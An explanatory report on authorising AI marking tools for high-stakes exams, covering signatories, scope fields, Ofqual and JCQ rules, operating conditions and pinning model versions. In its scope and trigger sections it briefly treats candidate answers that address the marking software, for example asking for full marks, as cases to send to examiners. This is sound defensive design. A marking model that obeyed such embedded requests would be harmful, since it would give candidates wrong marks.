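# Authorising AI tools for high-stakes assessment: scope limits, stages, monitoring and expansion

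## What a deployment authorisation is and who grants it

A deployment authorisation is a signed and dated decision that lets an organisation use a named automated assessment tool for stated purposes under stated conditions. An automated assessment tool is software that produces or proposes a judgement about a person, such as the mark for an exam answer, a diagnosis from a scan or a decision on a benefit claim. Some tools apply fixed rules, others run a model trained on past cases, and some now pass the case to a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT.

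A formal decision is necessary when an assessment is high-stakes, meaning that its result strongly affects a person's education, health, liberty, income or right to stay in a country. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos (2025), who both work for the exam provider Cambridge University Press & Assessment, make a similar point in *Ethical AI for language assessment* about language tests, which can affect a person's schooling, job and social opportunities. The stakes depend on how the result is used. The same English questions are low-stakes in a teacher's classroom test but high-stakes when a university uses the score to admit students.

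Official definitions differ on borderline cases. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) tells US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, access to education. Such a use counts as high-impact even with human oversight. But the words "principal basis" exclude some uses. A department could argue that an official who sees a proposed rating alongside three other documents is not relying principally on the rating, and this would be hard to disprove.

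OMB also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, including rule-based systems. The Canadian definition is better for high-stakes assessment, because a candidate who loses marks when a keyword list lacks a correct synonym is no better off than one who loses them to a language model.

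### Contracts, certificates and policies

Most organisations that use such tools already hold paperwork that resembles an authorisation, and the purchase contract is the most likely to be treated as one. In US state testing, suppliers do most of the technical work, and Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in large-scale assessment programs*, expect states to negotiate the use of AI through requests for proposals and change requests. Change requests are a routine part of managing a contract. The supplier proposes a new way of scoring, a manager agrees the price and the date, and the tool goes into use. Nobody has had to accept in writing the risk that the tool marks students wrongly, and the students are not a party to the agreement.

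The contract still matters because it gives the organisation the access it needs for later testing. When a Canadian department licenses proprietary software, for example, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the government to keep the right to access and test every released version, in case this is needed for an audit, investigation or court proceeding.

A deployment authorisation is separate from a product certificate. When a medical device regulator allows a scan-reading program onto the market, it has judged the program for an intended purpose, using evidence the maker supplied. It has not examined the scanners, patients or night staffing of a hospital that later buys the program. The hospital has to judge those itself, and it may reasonably refuse a product with a valid certificate.

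General AI policies are even further from a deployment authorisation, because they don't name a specific tool. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos draw ten principles and forty considerations from existing frameworks. One consideration is that providers should specify who should use an AI system, when, how and for what purpose. An exam board could adopt all forty without deciding whether a particular program may mark its chemistry paper.

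Ethics checklists come closer to an authorisation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deployment Phase Activity Booklet* (2025), produced with staff of the UK Ministry of Justice, has project teams answer yes-or-no questions and justify each answer. The questions cover whether an accountable party watches the key indicators, and whether there is a provision for taking the model offline and a fall-back plan. An authorisation should settle most of these questions. But the team that built or bought the system answers them, and the booklet contains no step at which somebody outside the team can refuse permission, so the completed checklist is a useful record of the team's thinking but does not give anyone permission to deploy the system.

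### Who knows what, and who stands to lose

Four parties have an interest in the decision to authorise a tool: its developer, the organisation that uses it, the body that authorises its use, and the person assessed. The first three can be hard to tell apart in practice, and the person assessed usually has no say in the decision.

The developer knows most about how the tool works and where it failed in testing. It risks losing a sale or damaging its reputation, but it does not have to live with a wrong mark. It may also know less about its tool than suppliers did when they built their scoring programs from scratch. Lorié and Dadey note that most current uses of language models in large-scale testing adapt an existing general-purpose model, and that proprietary models run on servers which neither the test supplier nor the state agency controls. The model's provider is then a fifth party, and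 the developer may know as little as its customer about what went into the model.

The user organisation knows the exam, the mark scheme and the candidates. It also has the strongest motive to authorise the tool, because it saves money and time if the tool works. Often it cannot inspect the product's code, model or data. OMB says an agency in that position may test the service by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. Under the second method the vendor tests its own product, so an agency should use the first if it can.

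An authorising body may be a regulator, an exam board, a hospital or a government department. It knows only what the others tell it unless it insists on independent evidence, which it has reason to do because it takes on responsibility. But the authorising body and the user organisation are often the same institution. An exam board that both marks the papers and approves the marking tool must separate the two roles internally, by ensuring that the people who would benefit from the saving don't sign the approval.

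A person being assessed may not know that software marked her work, and she can rarely refuse. If the mark is wrong, she may lose a university place. OMB asks agencies that run pilots to let people opt in and out where possible, but an exam candidate who opts out of the marking method may have no other exam to sit. Somebody therefore has to weigh the risk on her behalf before the exam takes place, and that person should be identifiable afterwards.

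### The authorisation to operate

Information security has long had a procedure for this kind of decision. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes how an organisation grants a computer system an "authorization to operate".

The organisation first sets the system's boundary by defining which elements belong to the system, including people and physical surroundings as well as machines and software. Each system has a single boundary so that one official is responsible for all of it. Where an outside company runs part of the system, a formal agreement should show where the boundary falls. Assessors then test the system's safeguards and report any weaknesses. The system's owner draws up a plan, with milestones, for the weaknesses it intends to fix. If the owner repairs something, the assessors test again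 and add the new findings to the record without removing their original results.

All of this goes to an authorising official, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only this official can accept it, and NIST does not permit delegation of that acceptance to anyone else in the organisation. The decision document then states:

- whether the official grants or denies the authorisation;
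- the terms and conditions, including any limits on how the system may operate;
- an end date, or the interval at which the official must review the decision;
- any events that trigger an earlier review.

The owner acknowledges the terms and puts them into effect, and the official keeps checking that the owner follows them.

An organisation can drop the end date and move to what NIST calls ongoing authorisation only if the system has passed a complete review that started from zero and a monitoring programme is running that is rigorous enough to keep the official informed. The official must still issue a new decision document to mark the change. Shared and cloud services have a shorter form, the "authorization to use", in which the customer's own official accepts the risk of relying on somebody else's system. That official has the same responsibility as one who authorises a system built in-house,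 however large or respectable the supplier. This is the closer precedent for an exam board that sends answers to a language model on another company's servers.

NIST's framework leaves a large gap for assessment tools because it covers only security and privacy. Its assessors check whether an intruder could alter the marks or read the candidates' names, but not whether the marks are right. A marking tool could satisfy every security control and still give two marks out of four to a perfect answer about photosynthesis. OMB recognises this difference in its memorandum, which keeps the existing authorisation-to-operate rules in force for AI systems and adds separate duties for high-impact AI. The form of the decision does carry over from information security: a boundary, a named official who accepts the remaining risk, written conditions and an end date.

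### Who signs in different settings

Under OMB's memorandum, an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys high-impact AI, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency chooses that person, though OMB encourages it to pick someone accountable for the programme's outcome. Before signing, that person must receive comments from a reviewer who took no part in the development. The agency's Chief AI Officer can also certify that a small pilot may go ahead without the full set of practices, and can waive particular requirements. A waiver needs a written justification and a new certification every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. All of these people work for the agency that wants to use the tool, so the strength of the check depends on the reviewer's independence from colleagues.

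Canada requires more senior approval for automated systems with greater impact. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, systems at the two lower impact levels need no special approval to operate. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists an amendment of 24 June 2025 that strengthened senior-level accountability, so a department should take its approval levels from the amended text. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, whose decisions affect the income of nearly every adult in the country.

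The level comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and its 41 mitigation questions up to 77. A project that scores above 75% of the risk points is at Level IV, and one between 51% and 75% is at Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off its risk score. The scoring rules suggest that the percentage is then calculated from the reduced score, which could change who must approve the project. For example, a project with 130 risk points scores 77% and needs approval from ministers. The deduction would lower its score to 110.5 points, or 65%, and the deputy head could approve it.

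That may be defensible, since good safeguards reduce risk. It is harder to defend the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instruction that departments select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On a risk question, a department's ignorance about its own system can then lower the seniority of the person who must approve it. An authorising body that borrows the Canadian scheme should instead score an unknown as the worst case.

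In England the exam boards decide how to mark, within rules set by their regulator, Ofqual. Ofqual (2024) first published its approach to AI in April 2024 and updated it on 16 July 2026. The five objectives of its work on AI are fairness for students, the validity of qualifications, security, public confidence and innovation. Innovation can conflict with the other four. Ofqual's working paper of January 2026, *Principles of AI use in marking*, examines high-stakes marking. In the accompanying blog post, Ofqual (2026) describes the paper as a contribution to debate rather than a set of definitive answers. The paper doesn't give boards permission to use AI, so a board would still have to write its own authorisation.

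The European Union classifies AI systems by risk instead of approving individual tools. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos interpret the EU AI Act as classifying systems that evaluate learning outcomes, mark extended answers or detect malpractice in language tests as high-risk, because the results may determine a person's education or employment. High-risk systems are subject to specific obligations, but the National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these until 2 December 2027 for educational assessment. A European board that introduces a marking tool for the summer 2027 exams will therefore do so before the obligations apply. Even after they apply, a board will not be able to judge from the high-risk classification whether a tool is good enough for a particular exam paper.

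| Setting | Who decides | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public exams | The exam board, within its regulator's rules | The tool's use in that board's exams |
| Medical devices | The device regulator, then the hospital | The product for an intended purpose, then its use on that hospital's patients |
| US federal agencies | The official who signs the risk acceptance; the Chief AI Officer for pilots and waivers | One high-impact use of AI |
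| Canadian federal departments (2023 text) | No special approval at Levels I and II; the deputy head at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV | One automated decision system |
| Educational assessment in the EU | The exam body, subject to the Act's high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | The tool's use in that body's exams |

### An invented exam board

Suppose an exam board wants a tool to mark ten short-answer science questions, such as why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same drawer. Each answer earns 0 to 4 marks, for a maximum of 40. The board has 100,000 candidates, so there are 1,000,000 answers to mark. Examiners currently mark all of them. The board would eventually like the tool to mark them alone, which in England would conflict with Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker.

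The board compares the tool's marks with a reference judgement, which is the mark a panel of senior examiners agree on for the same answer. It defines a serious error as a mark that differs from the reference judgement by at least 2.

If 1 response in 100 contains a serious error, there will be 10,000 such errors. If they occur independently, they will affect about 9,560 candidates, or nearly one in ten. At 1 in 1,000, they will affect just under 1,000 candidates. Before it signs anything, the board should also know that the definition of a serious error misses small errors that add up. If a tool gave one mark too few on every answer, a candidate would lose 10 marks out of 40 without the tool making any serious errors. The board can keep the definition, because examiners can apply it answer by answer, but it will need to monitor total marks as well.

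The board is both the user and the authorising body in this case. It therefore gives the decision to its director of assessment, who answers for the accuracy of results, and keeps it away from the head of operations, whose budget would gain from the saving. A reviewer from outside the project reports to the director directly. The authorisation opens with this clause:

> The Director of Assessment authorises the board to use the marking tool named in this document, on the conditions below, and personally accepts the remaining risk. The authorisation lasts twelve months from the date of signature. Only a new signed decision, not a contract, product certificate or general policy, can renew or widen it.

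## Setting the permitted tasks, people and role

The invented board's authorisation now has a named tool, a signatory and an end date, but it doesn't yet limit what examiners may do with the tool. The scope does this. It sets out the tasks, the people and the part in the decision that the authorisation covers. A hurried manager might write it like this:

> Examiners may use the tool to support the marking of science assessments and related activities.

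Few people would object to this sentence, because it permits almost anything. An examiner could give the tool a six-mark essay question or a practical report from an overseas school. She could also accept every mark it proposes without reading the answers, and say truthfully that the tool supported her marking. The board would do better to split the scope into seven fields and fill in each one:

- the task and question types;
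- the people assessed;
- the languages;
- the tool's part in the decision;
- the permitted use of its output;
- the cases it must pass to a person;
- the forbidden uses.

### Tasks and question types

"Science" is too broad for the first field. One science paper can contain multiple-choice items, calculations, labelled diagrams and long explanations, and each makes different demands on a marker. Ofqual notes in its January 2026 working paper that questions giving students more freedom produce a wider range of answers and tend to be harder to mark consistently. The board can therefore infer very little from good results on "Name the gas that plants absorb" about how the tool would mark "Explain why the student's results may be unreliable".

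The design of older marking programs partly limited their use. Developers often built a separate program for each task, so a board that wanted to add a question first had to collect answers marked by people and train the program on them. Ofqual describes the possibility of a single system for different tasks and populations as a significant attraction of generative models. This flexibility is also a hazard, because a language model will return a mark for almost any answer and mark scheme, even if nobody has tested it on that kind of question. The board then has only its own rules, and any software controls that enforce them, to restrict the tool to the questions it was meant for.

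"Short-answer questions" is better than "science", but people will still disagree about whether it includes an answer with three sentences and a sketch graph. The board could define the type by features that a clerk can check, such as an answer in words, a maximum of 4 marks and a mark scheme that lists every creditworthy point. Listing its ten questions individually would be stricter, because next year's paper would fall outside the scope until somebody widened it. That inconvenience seems worthwhile for a first authorisation, as the board does not yet know from experience which differences between questions affect the tool's performance.

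### People and languages

The second field identifies the candidates by qualification, age and the place where they sit the exam. Place matters because an awarding organisation, a body that sets and awards qualifications, may sell the same paper in several countries. Ofqual warned in its 2024 statement that AI requirements may differ between countries. For example, a use that Ofqual accepts for candidates in England may break the rules in Wales.

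The field should also leave out groups for whom the board has no evidence. Studies cited in Ofqual's working paper found that AI marking performed differently across demographic groups, and an average can hide such a difference. Suppose 5,000 of the board's 100,000 candidates are recent arrivals who write unusual English, and the tool makes a serious error on 1 in 10 of their answers and 1 in 200 of everyone else's. The overall rate would be just under 1 in 100, but those 5,000 candidates would receive more than half of the serious errors.

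If the tool is used to catch examiners' mistakes, leaving out a group of candidates denies them a check that the others get, so the board should give them a second human marker instead.

Language needs a separate field because a candidate can belong to a permitted group and still answer in an unexpected language. Many language models will mark an answer in Welsh or Polish without any warning to the board. The approved languages for questions and answers should be listed separately, since evidence that a tool can handle a language in one doesn't show that it can in the other.

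### The tool's part in the decision

The same tool can do much more harm in one role than in another, even if it marks the same answers equally well. The earlier example had 1 serious error in every 100 answers, or 10,000 in all.

If the tool marks alone, all 10,000 wrong marks reach candidates. If examiners re-mark a random tenth of the answers and correct every error they find, about 9,000 still reach them. If an examiner sees the tool's mark beside each answer and decides whether to accept it, the number depends on how alert she is. An examiner who notices half of the errors lets 5,000 through.

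The board could instead have examiners mark every answer first and use the tool only to flag answers where its mark differs from theirs by at least 2. If the examiner was right, a serious error by the tool then leads to an unnecessary second look, and the candidate's mark stays the same unless the second examiner defers to the tool. The word "support" could describe all of these arrangements except the tool marking alone. A board that specifies the task and the people but leaves the role vague has therefore not decided how much risk it is accepting.

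Ofqual also argues in its working paper that the evidence required should increase with the tool's influence on the outcome. It distinguishes between software that produces the main mark, software that produces a mark used only to monitor examiners, and software that gives no mark but picks out answers that look atypical. The authorisation can allow greater reliance on the tool in later stages, but the tool's role in each stage needs to be in writing.

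#### Ofqual's rule and its reasons

In England, AI cannot be given the role of sole marker of students' work. Ofqual, the regulator, wrote to all awarding organisations in September 2023 to confirm that this use does not comply with its regulations, and it explained why in a 2024 statement.

One reason is that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual's conditions require boards to differentiate between students by criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. In *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and concludes that software marking alone cannot meet it. The definition also covers review, so on a natural reading a board could not satisfy the rule by having people mark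 the papers and then letting software decide the appeals.

Ofqual's other reason was its concern that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the tool awards marks could make the system unfair.

A developer can, in principle, answer the precautionary reason with evidence that its tool is more accurate than examiners and no more biased. But Ofqual reads its rules as requiring a person, so even excellent results would leave sole use non-compliant until it changed the rules or its reading of them. Ofqual has left room for such a change. In 2024 it wrote that it would need more information and evidence to be assured that sole marking by AI was appropriate, and the working paper accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions.

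Ofqual is much more favourable to using AI to check human markers than to replace them. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, but can detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. In a blog post that month, Ofqual wrote that AI was promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

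In one passage of the working paper, Ofqual writes that use of AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, where the 2024 statement had only "sole". If a tool marks everything and examiners re-mark a tenth, a board could argue that the tool isn't the sole marker, but it would find it much harder to argue that the tool isn't the primary one. However, Ofqual uses only "sole" elsewhere in the paper, and a working paper is not a regulation. A board that wants to try such an arrangement should get a written answer from Ofqual before paying for the software.

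Ofqual's July 2026 update describes three aims: to enable safe innovation and growth driven by AI, to keep its regulation proportionate, transparent and effective, and to continue managing risks to qualifications. The summary is more positive about AI than the old one, with new references to efficiency, productivity and growth. The bar on using AI as the sole marker remained in place after the update, as Ofqual repeated it that November during a dispute over coursework.

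#### Describing the human's part

The bar applies to AI, and Ofqual's 2024 definition of AI is fairly narrow. It excludes computer-based marking if human experts clearly set the marking rules and the system cannot adapt beyond them. A keyword-matching program could therefore mark alone without falling under the 2024 objection to AI. The board should still fill in the role field for such a program as it would for an AI tool, since its wrong marks harm candidates just as much.

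To make human oversight work in practice, the role field should also record who marks first, what that person can see at the time, and whose mark stands when the two marks differ. Stating only that a human will be involved is not enough. Ravindran argues in *AI in Assessment*, an opinion piece for the education site FE News, that adding a human reviewer at the end of an automated process can create false assurance, with oversight that exists only in theory. For example, the reviewer may have ten seconds per answer, or may see only the tool's mark and a summary.

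### What may happen to the marks

Once a mark is in a spreadsheet, people can use it for purposes that nobody approved. The invented board might start with a tool that flags doubtful marking, as Ofqual encourages. At the end of the summer, the head of operations could rank examiners by how often the tool disagreed with them and decide not to rehire the bottom fifth, some of whom may have had the most difficult scripts. The tool would then be a high-stakes assessment of the examiners, whose income would depend on it, although the board had tested it only as a check on candidates' marks.

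Schools can do something similar with low-stakes marks. Tech Digest's *UK teachers get green light to use AI for marking and admin* (2025), which relays a BBC report, describes government training materials that tell teachers in England to use AI for "low-stakes" marking, such as quizzes and homework, and to check its output for accuracy. This limit is sensible when the teacher marks the quiz, but the school might later use a year of quiz marks to predict a pupil's A-level grades for her university applications. The marks would then be high-stakes, even though the teacher had checked them quickly, with no reason to expect this use.

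The authorisation should therefore name the permitted uses of the output, not just the tool's purpose. An auditor can check a use such as "to choose answers for a second examiner to mark", but a purpose such as "to improve marking quality" is broad enough to permit ranking examiners.

Candidates' answers need the same protection, because a developer may want them as training data. *Using AI with confidence*, guidance from the awarding organisation NCFE for schools and colleges that mark its qualifications, requires them to get consent from both the learner and their carer before the learner's work is used to train an AI model, unless copyright law already allows this.

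### Cases to pass on and uses to forbid

Some answers within the permitted task will still be unsuitable for the tool. According to Ofqual's working paper, the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their real accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on them to identify unsuitable answers. If only low-confidence answers went to an examiner, a wrong mark given with high confidence would go unchecked.

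The board can add triggers that depend on the answer itself. An examiner should take over if an answer contains a drawing, is partly illegible or runs far beyond the expected length. An examiner should also take over if a candidate has written an instruction to the marking software, such as a request for full marks, or has disclosed that somebody is hurting her. The board could also run the tool twice on each answer and send the answer to an examiner if the marks differ, since Ofqual notes that systems based on language models do not always give the same output for the same response. Matching marks are only weak evidence that the mark is right, because the tool can repeat the same mistake.

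If 3% of the board's answers meet a trigger, examiners will have 30,000 to deal with during the busiest weeks of the year. The board must therefore estimate the number before it signs, or managers will be tempted to loosen the triggers in July.

A list of forbidden uses is helpful even when the other fields already state what is allowed, because a busy examiner is more likely to notice "do not use the tool for appeals" than to infer it from the absence of appeals elsewhere. But people may assume that any use missing from the list is allowed, so the field should first forbid every use that the authorisation doesn't expressly permit, and then name the ones that people are most likely to try.

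### The dispute over coursework

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, has issued a permission that leaves most of these fields empty. It applies to teacher-marked coursework that counts towards pupils' qualifications. Critics attacked it in November 2026.

Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an agency story in an Indian daily relaying a Mail on Sunday report, reports the objections of Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school that bans AI marking. He complained that there are no limits on which tools teachers may use, that teachers have received no training, and that there is no evidence that a mainstream chatbot can mark coursework. He also thought it absurd to let teachers use AI while threatening pupils with severe penalties for using it.

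The news site HeadTopics carried the replies in *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. A JCQ spokesperson said that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking and that expert human oversight must remain. Ofqual repeated that AI cannot be the only marker in any regulated assessment. The Department for Education said that AI can reduce teachers' workload but cannot replace their judgement about the final mark, although the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that she did not believe AI had a place in marking.

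JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), which took effect on 30 April 2025, lets a school or college decide, after considering data privacy, whether its teachers can use AI tools to help mark. Both news accounts present this permission as new, but schools had already had it for more than a year and a half. The software may not mark alone. An assessor must read each piece of work in full, decide its mark regardless of what the tool proposed, and take responsibility for the result.

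Van Reyk is right about the tools. JCQ lists chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but only to explain what AI is, and it tells schools that the list is not an endorsement and they must investigate suppliers themselves. He is largely right about training too. JCQ requires schools to ensure that teachers are familiar with AI tools and their risks, but this duty appears among measures against cheating by pupils, and a school could meet it without its teachers learning what errors chatbots make when marking essays.

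His complaint about double standards is weaker. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says* shows how strongly the regulator had been warning pupils, who can lose an entire qualification. But coursework is meant to show what the pupil can do, which undeclared help from AI prevents, whereas a teacher's marking is meant to give the right mark. The pupil's proper complaint is that the tool may be inaccurate, and that complaint would be just as strong if pupils could use AI freely.

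JCQ and Ofqual answered by identifying the human who remains responsible. A history teacher therefore knows who must answer for a wrong mark, but not whether a chatbot is fit to mark a 4,000-word essay or what to do when its mark is ten higher than hers. Of the seven fields, JCQ's text covers the tool's part in the decision quite well. It gives almost no guidance on which subjects or types of coursework are suitable, which pupils' work the tool can handle, or what else a school may do with the marks.

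Even the human's role is difficult to enforce. A teacher who reads thirty essays in full before checking the chatbot's marks may leave the same record as one who skims them and copies the marks. The careful teacher also saves little time, so teachers gain most from the tool by skipping the full read. NCFE concedes that full review may reduce some of the time-saving benefits. Schools could make copying harder by having teachers record their own mark before they see the tool's.

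NCFE's guidance goes further than JCQ's. Schools and colleges must train assessors to use AI effectively for marking and ensure that assessors review every submission. They must also give staff a way to resolve disagreements with the tool, monitor its output for errors and bias, and, during NCFE's external quality checks, tell NCFE about any use of AI. These requirements meet the objection about training and give NCFE some chance of noticing misuse.

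They still don't name an approved tool. NCFE lists documented testing of a tool's accuracy as optional "best practice" for schools and colleges, so a college could meet every requirement without finding out before first use whether its tool marks accurately. NCFE also recommends tools that adapt to assessors' corrections, which is hard to reconcile with approving a fixed version.

In effect, JCQ's permission makes every school responsible for authorising AI tools. Most schools have neither the marked scripts nor the statisticians to test a chatbot, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to try. The exam boards have both, so they could publish a scope for each coursework task, naming the tools they have tested and the work they tested them for. Schools would then decide whether to use those tools.

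### The board's clause rewritten

The invented board can now replace its one-sentence scope. It chooses the checking role, in line with Ofqual's position, and fills in the seven fields as follows.

| Field | Wording in the authorisation |
|---|---|
| Task and question types | Questions 1 to 10 of this summer's science paper, answered in words and worth 0 to 4 marks each. |
| People assessed | Candidates aged 15 to 17 who sit the paper at schools in England, except those who use a scribe. |
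| Languages | Questions and answers in English only. |
| Part in the decision | An examiner marks every answer without seeing the tool's mark. If the marks differ by 2 or more, a second examiner marks the answer without seeing either. If the two examiners disagree, a senior examiner decides. The tool's mark never becomes the result or part of an average. |
| Use of the output | The board may use the tool's marks only to choose answers for second marking and to monitor the tool. |
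| Cases to pass on | Two examiners mark any answer that contains a drawing, is partly illegible, exceeds 100 words or addresses the marking software. They do the same for every answer outside the permitted people or languages. A disclosure of harm goes to the safeguarding lead the same day. |
| Forbidden uses | The board permits no other use. In particular, nobody may use the tool to mark other questions, decide appeals, predict grades, rank or pay examiners, or train software. |

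An examiner who reads this knows that she can't give the tool an essay or accept its marks without reading them, and the head of operations knows that he can't use it to decide whom to rehire.

He may object that the clause saves him no money, and he is right for the first summer, because examiners still mark a million answers. If they and the tool each make serious errors on 1 answer in 100, independently of each other, the comparison will send roughly 20,000 answers to a second examiner. That adds 2% to the marking, not counting the cases the board passes on. The figure will probably be higher, because an examiner who is one mark too generous and a tool that is one mark too harsh also produce a gap of 2 marks. In return, the board catches many of the 10,000 serious errors its examiners would otherwise have sent out.

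## Fixing the operating conditions and the software version

The invented board's authorisation refers to "the marking tool named in this document", but a product name doesn't identify what the board tested. Suppose the tool made a serious error on 1 answer in 100 during testing, when it used one version of a language model, one set of instructions and scans of a certain quality, and examiners had time to deal with the answers it passed on. If the board then buys different scanners, or the supplier rewrites the instructions, the 1-in-100 figure applies only to the old arrangement. The new one may be better or worse, and the board won't know which until it tests the tool again.

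The authorisation therefore needs to list the operating conditions required for the authorised use: the software version, inputs, equipment, staffing and setting. The conditions other than the software are easy to forget, as a well-known medical case shows.

### The eye screening tool in Thai clinics

Google Health developed a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, whereas Thai patients had waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the program in eleven Thai clinics.

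Google had designed the program to reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow connections caused further delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

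The researchers responded by changing the procedure. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

Results published since then suggest that the program's accuracy holds up in clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The program detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%. In India, the program has screened more than 600,000 patients. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had experts grade a sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites there, and the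 program detected 97.0% of severe cases.

However, the tool still rejected 20.9% of the Indian images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the experts. It rejected nearly a third of images from patients over 60. The 97.0% figure covers only gradable images, so an authorising body that looked at accuracy alone would overlook the patients whose images were rejected. The invented board could make the same mistake. It expects to send 3% of answers, or 30,000, to two examiners, but if poor scans led the tool to reject a fifth of answers, the number would rise to 200,000.

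### What to record

The board can describe its arrangement under eight headings.

| Condition | What the authorisation records |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier, the exact version and the earliest date on which the supplier may withdraw it |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the mark scheme and any example answers |
| Settings | The amount of randomness, any thresholds, the number of runs per answer and which run counts |
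| Surrounding software | Handwriting recognition, content filters and any program that turns the model's output into a mark |
| Input quality | The scan resolution, the minimum legibility and the expected share of rejected answers |
| Equipment and connection | The scanner models, and the time the tool takes per answer on the busiest day |
| Staff | Who operates the tool, what training they need and how many examiners are free to take the answers it passes on |
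| Workload | The number of answers per day and the fastest pace that managers may set for examiners |

A hospital would list cameras instead of scanners. Cameras can vary a great deal even within one programme. The Thai screening images in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* came from seven camera models, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

Staff and workload belong on the list because hurried examiners let more wrong marks through.

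### Four kinds of marking system

The kind of system a board buys affects how far it can fix the operating conditions and software version. Ofqual's working paper compares four kinds. In a feature-based program, people choose most of the measurements, such as an answer's length or the words in it, and the program learns how to combine them from answers marked by people. A neural network trained on marked answers learns its own features. A fine-tuned language model is a general model given extra training on marked answers, while a prompted one receives only instructions, typically with the mark scheme and the candidate's answer.

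| Property | Feature-based program | Trained neural network | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how it produces a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| It marks on features relevant to the skill being assessed | Designers control this | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The same answer always produces the same output | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
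| Its marks are reliable | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| Its builders can specify all the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Its builders control the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the data for fine-tuning | No |
| It may learn bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may learn bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The board can fix almost everything about a feature-based program in advance except the quality of its marks. For a prompted language model, it can fix only the prompt, the settings and, if the supplier cooperates, the version, and it has to find out the rest by testing. The "No" under bias from human marking needs a qualification, because a prompt that includes sample answers with examiners' marks could lead the model to reproduce those examiners' habits.

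Most candidates in England write by hand, so software must turn their scanned answers into text before any of these systems can mark them. Ofqual warns that recognition software built on language models may be biased towards common words, "correct" apparent errors and read the same scan differently on different occasions. For example, an examiner could reject "glucogen" because it might mean either glycogen or glucagon. If the software changes it to "glycogen", the candidate gains a mark for a word she didn't write. If the transcription varies, even a simple feature-based program will mark inconsistently, so the recognition software needs a fixed version too.

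### Pinning the version

Software requests a language model from a supplier by name. Some names, called aliases, point to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. Others identify a single version, or snapshot, and a customer who always requests the same snapshot has pinned the version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, used an alias ending in "latest" in its main experiments and didn't log which version answered. A separate test on the same day did log the version, and it was the same for all 2,250 requests.

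*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine model suppliers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that customers could use to pin a version, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. DeepSeek kept one name in service from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions.

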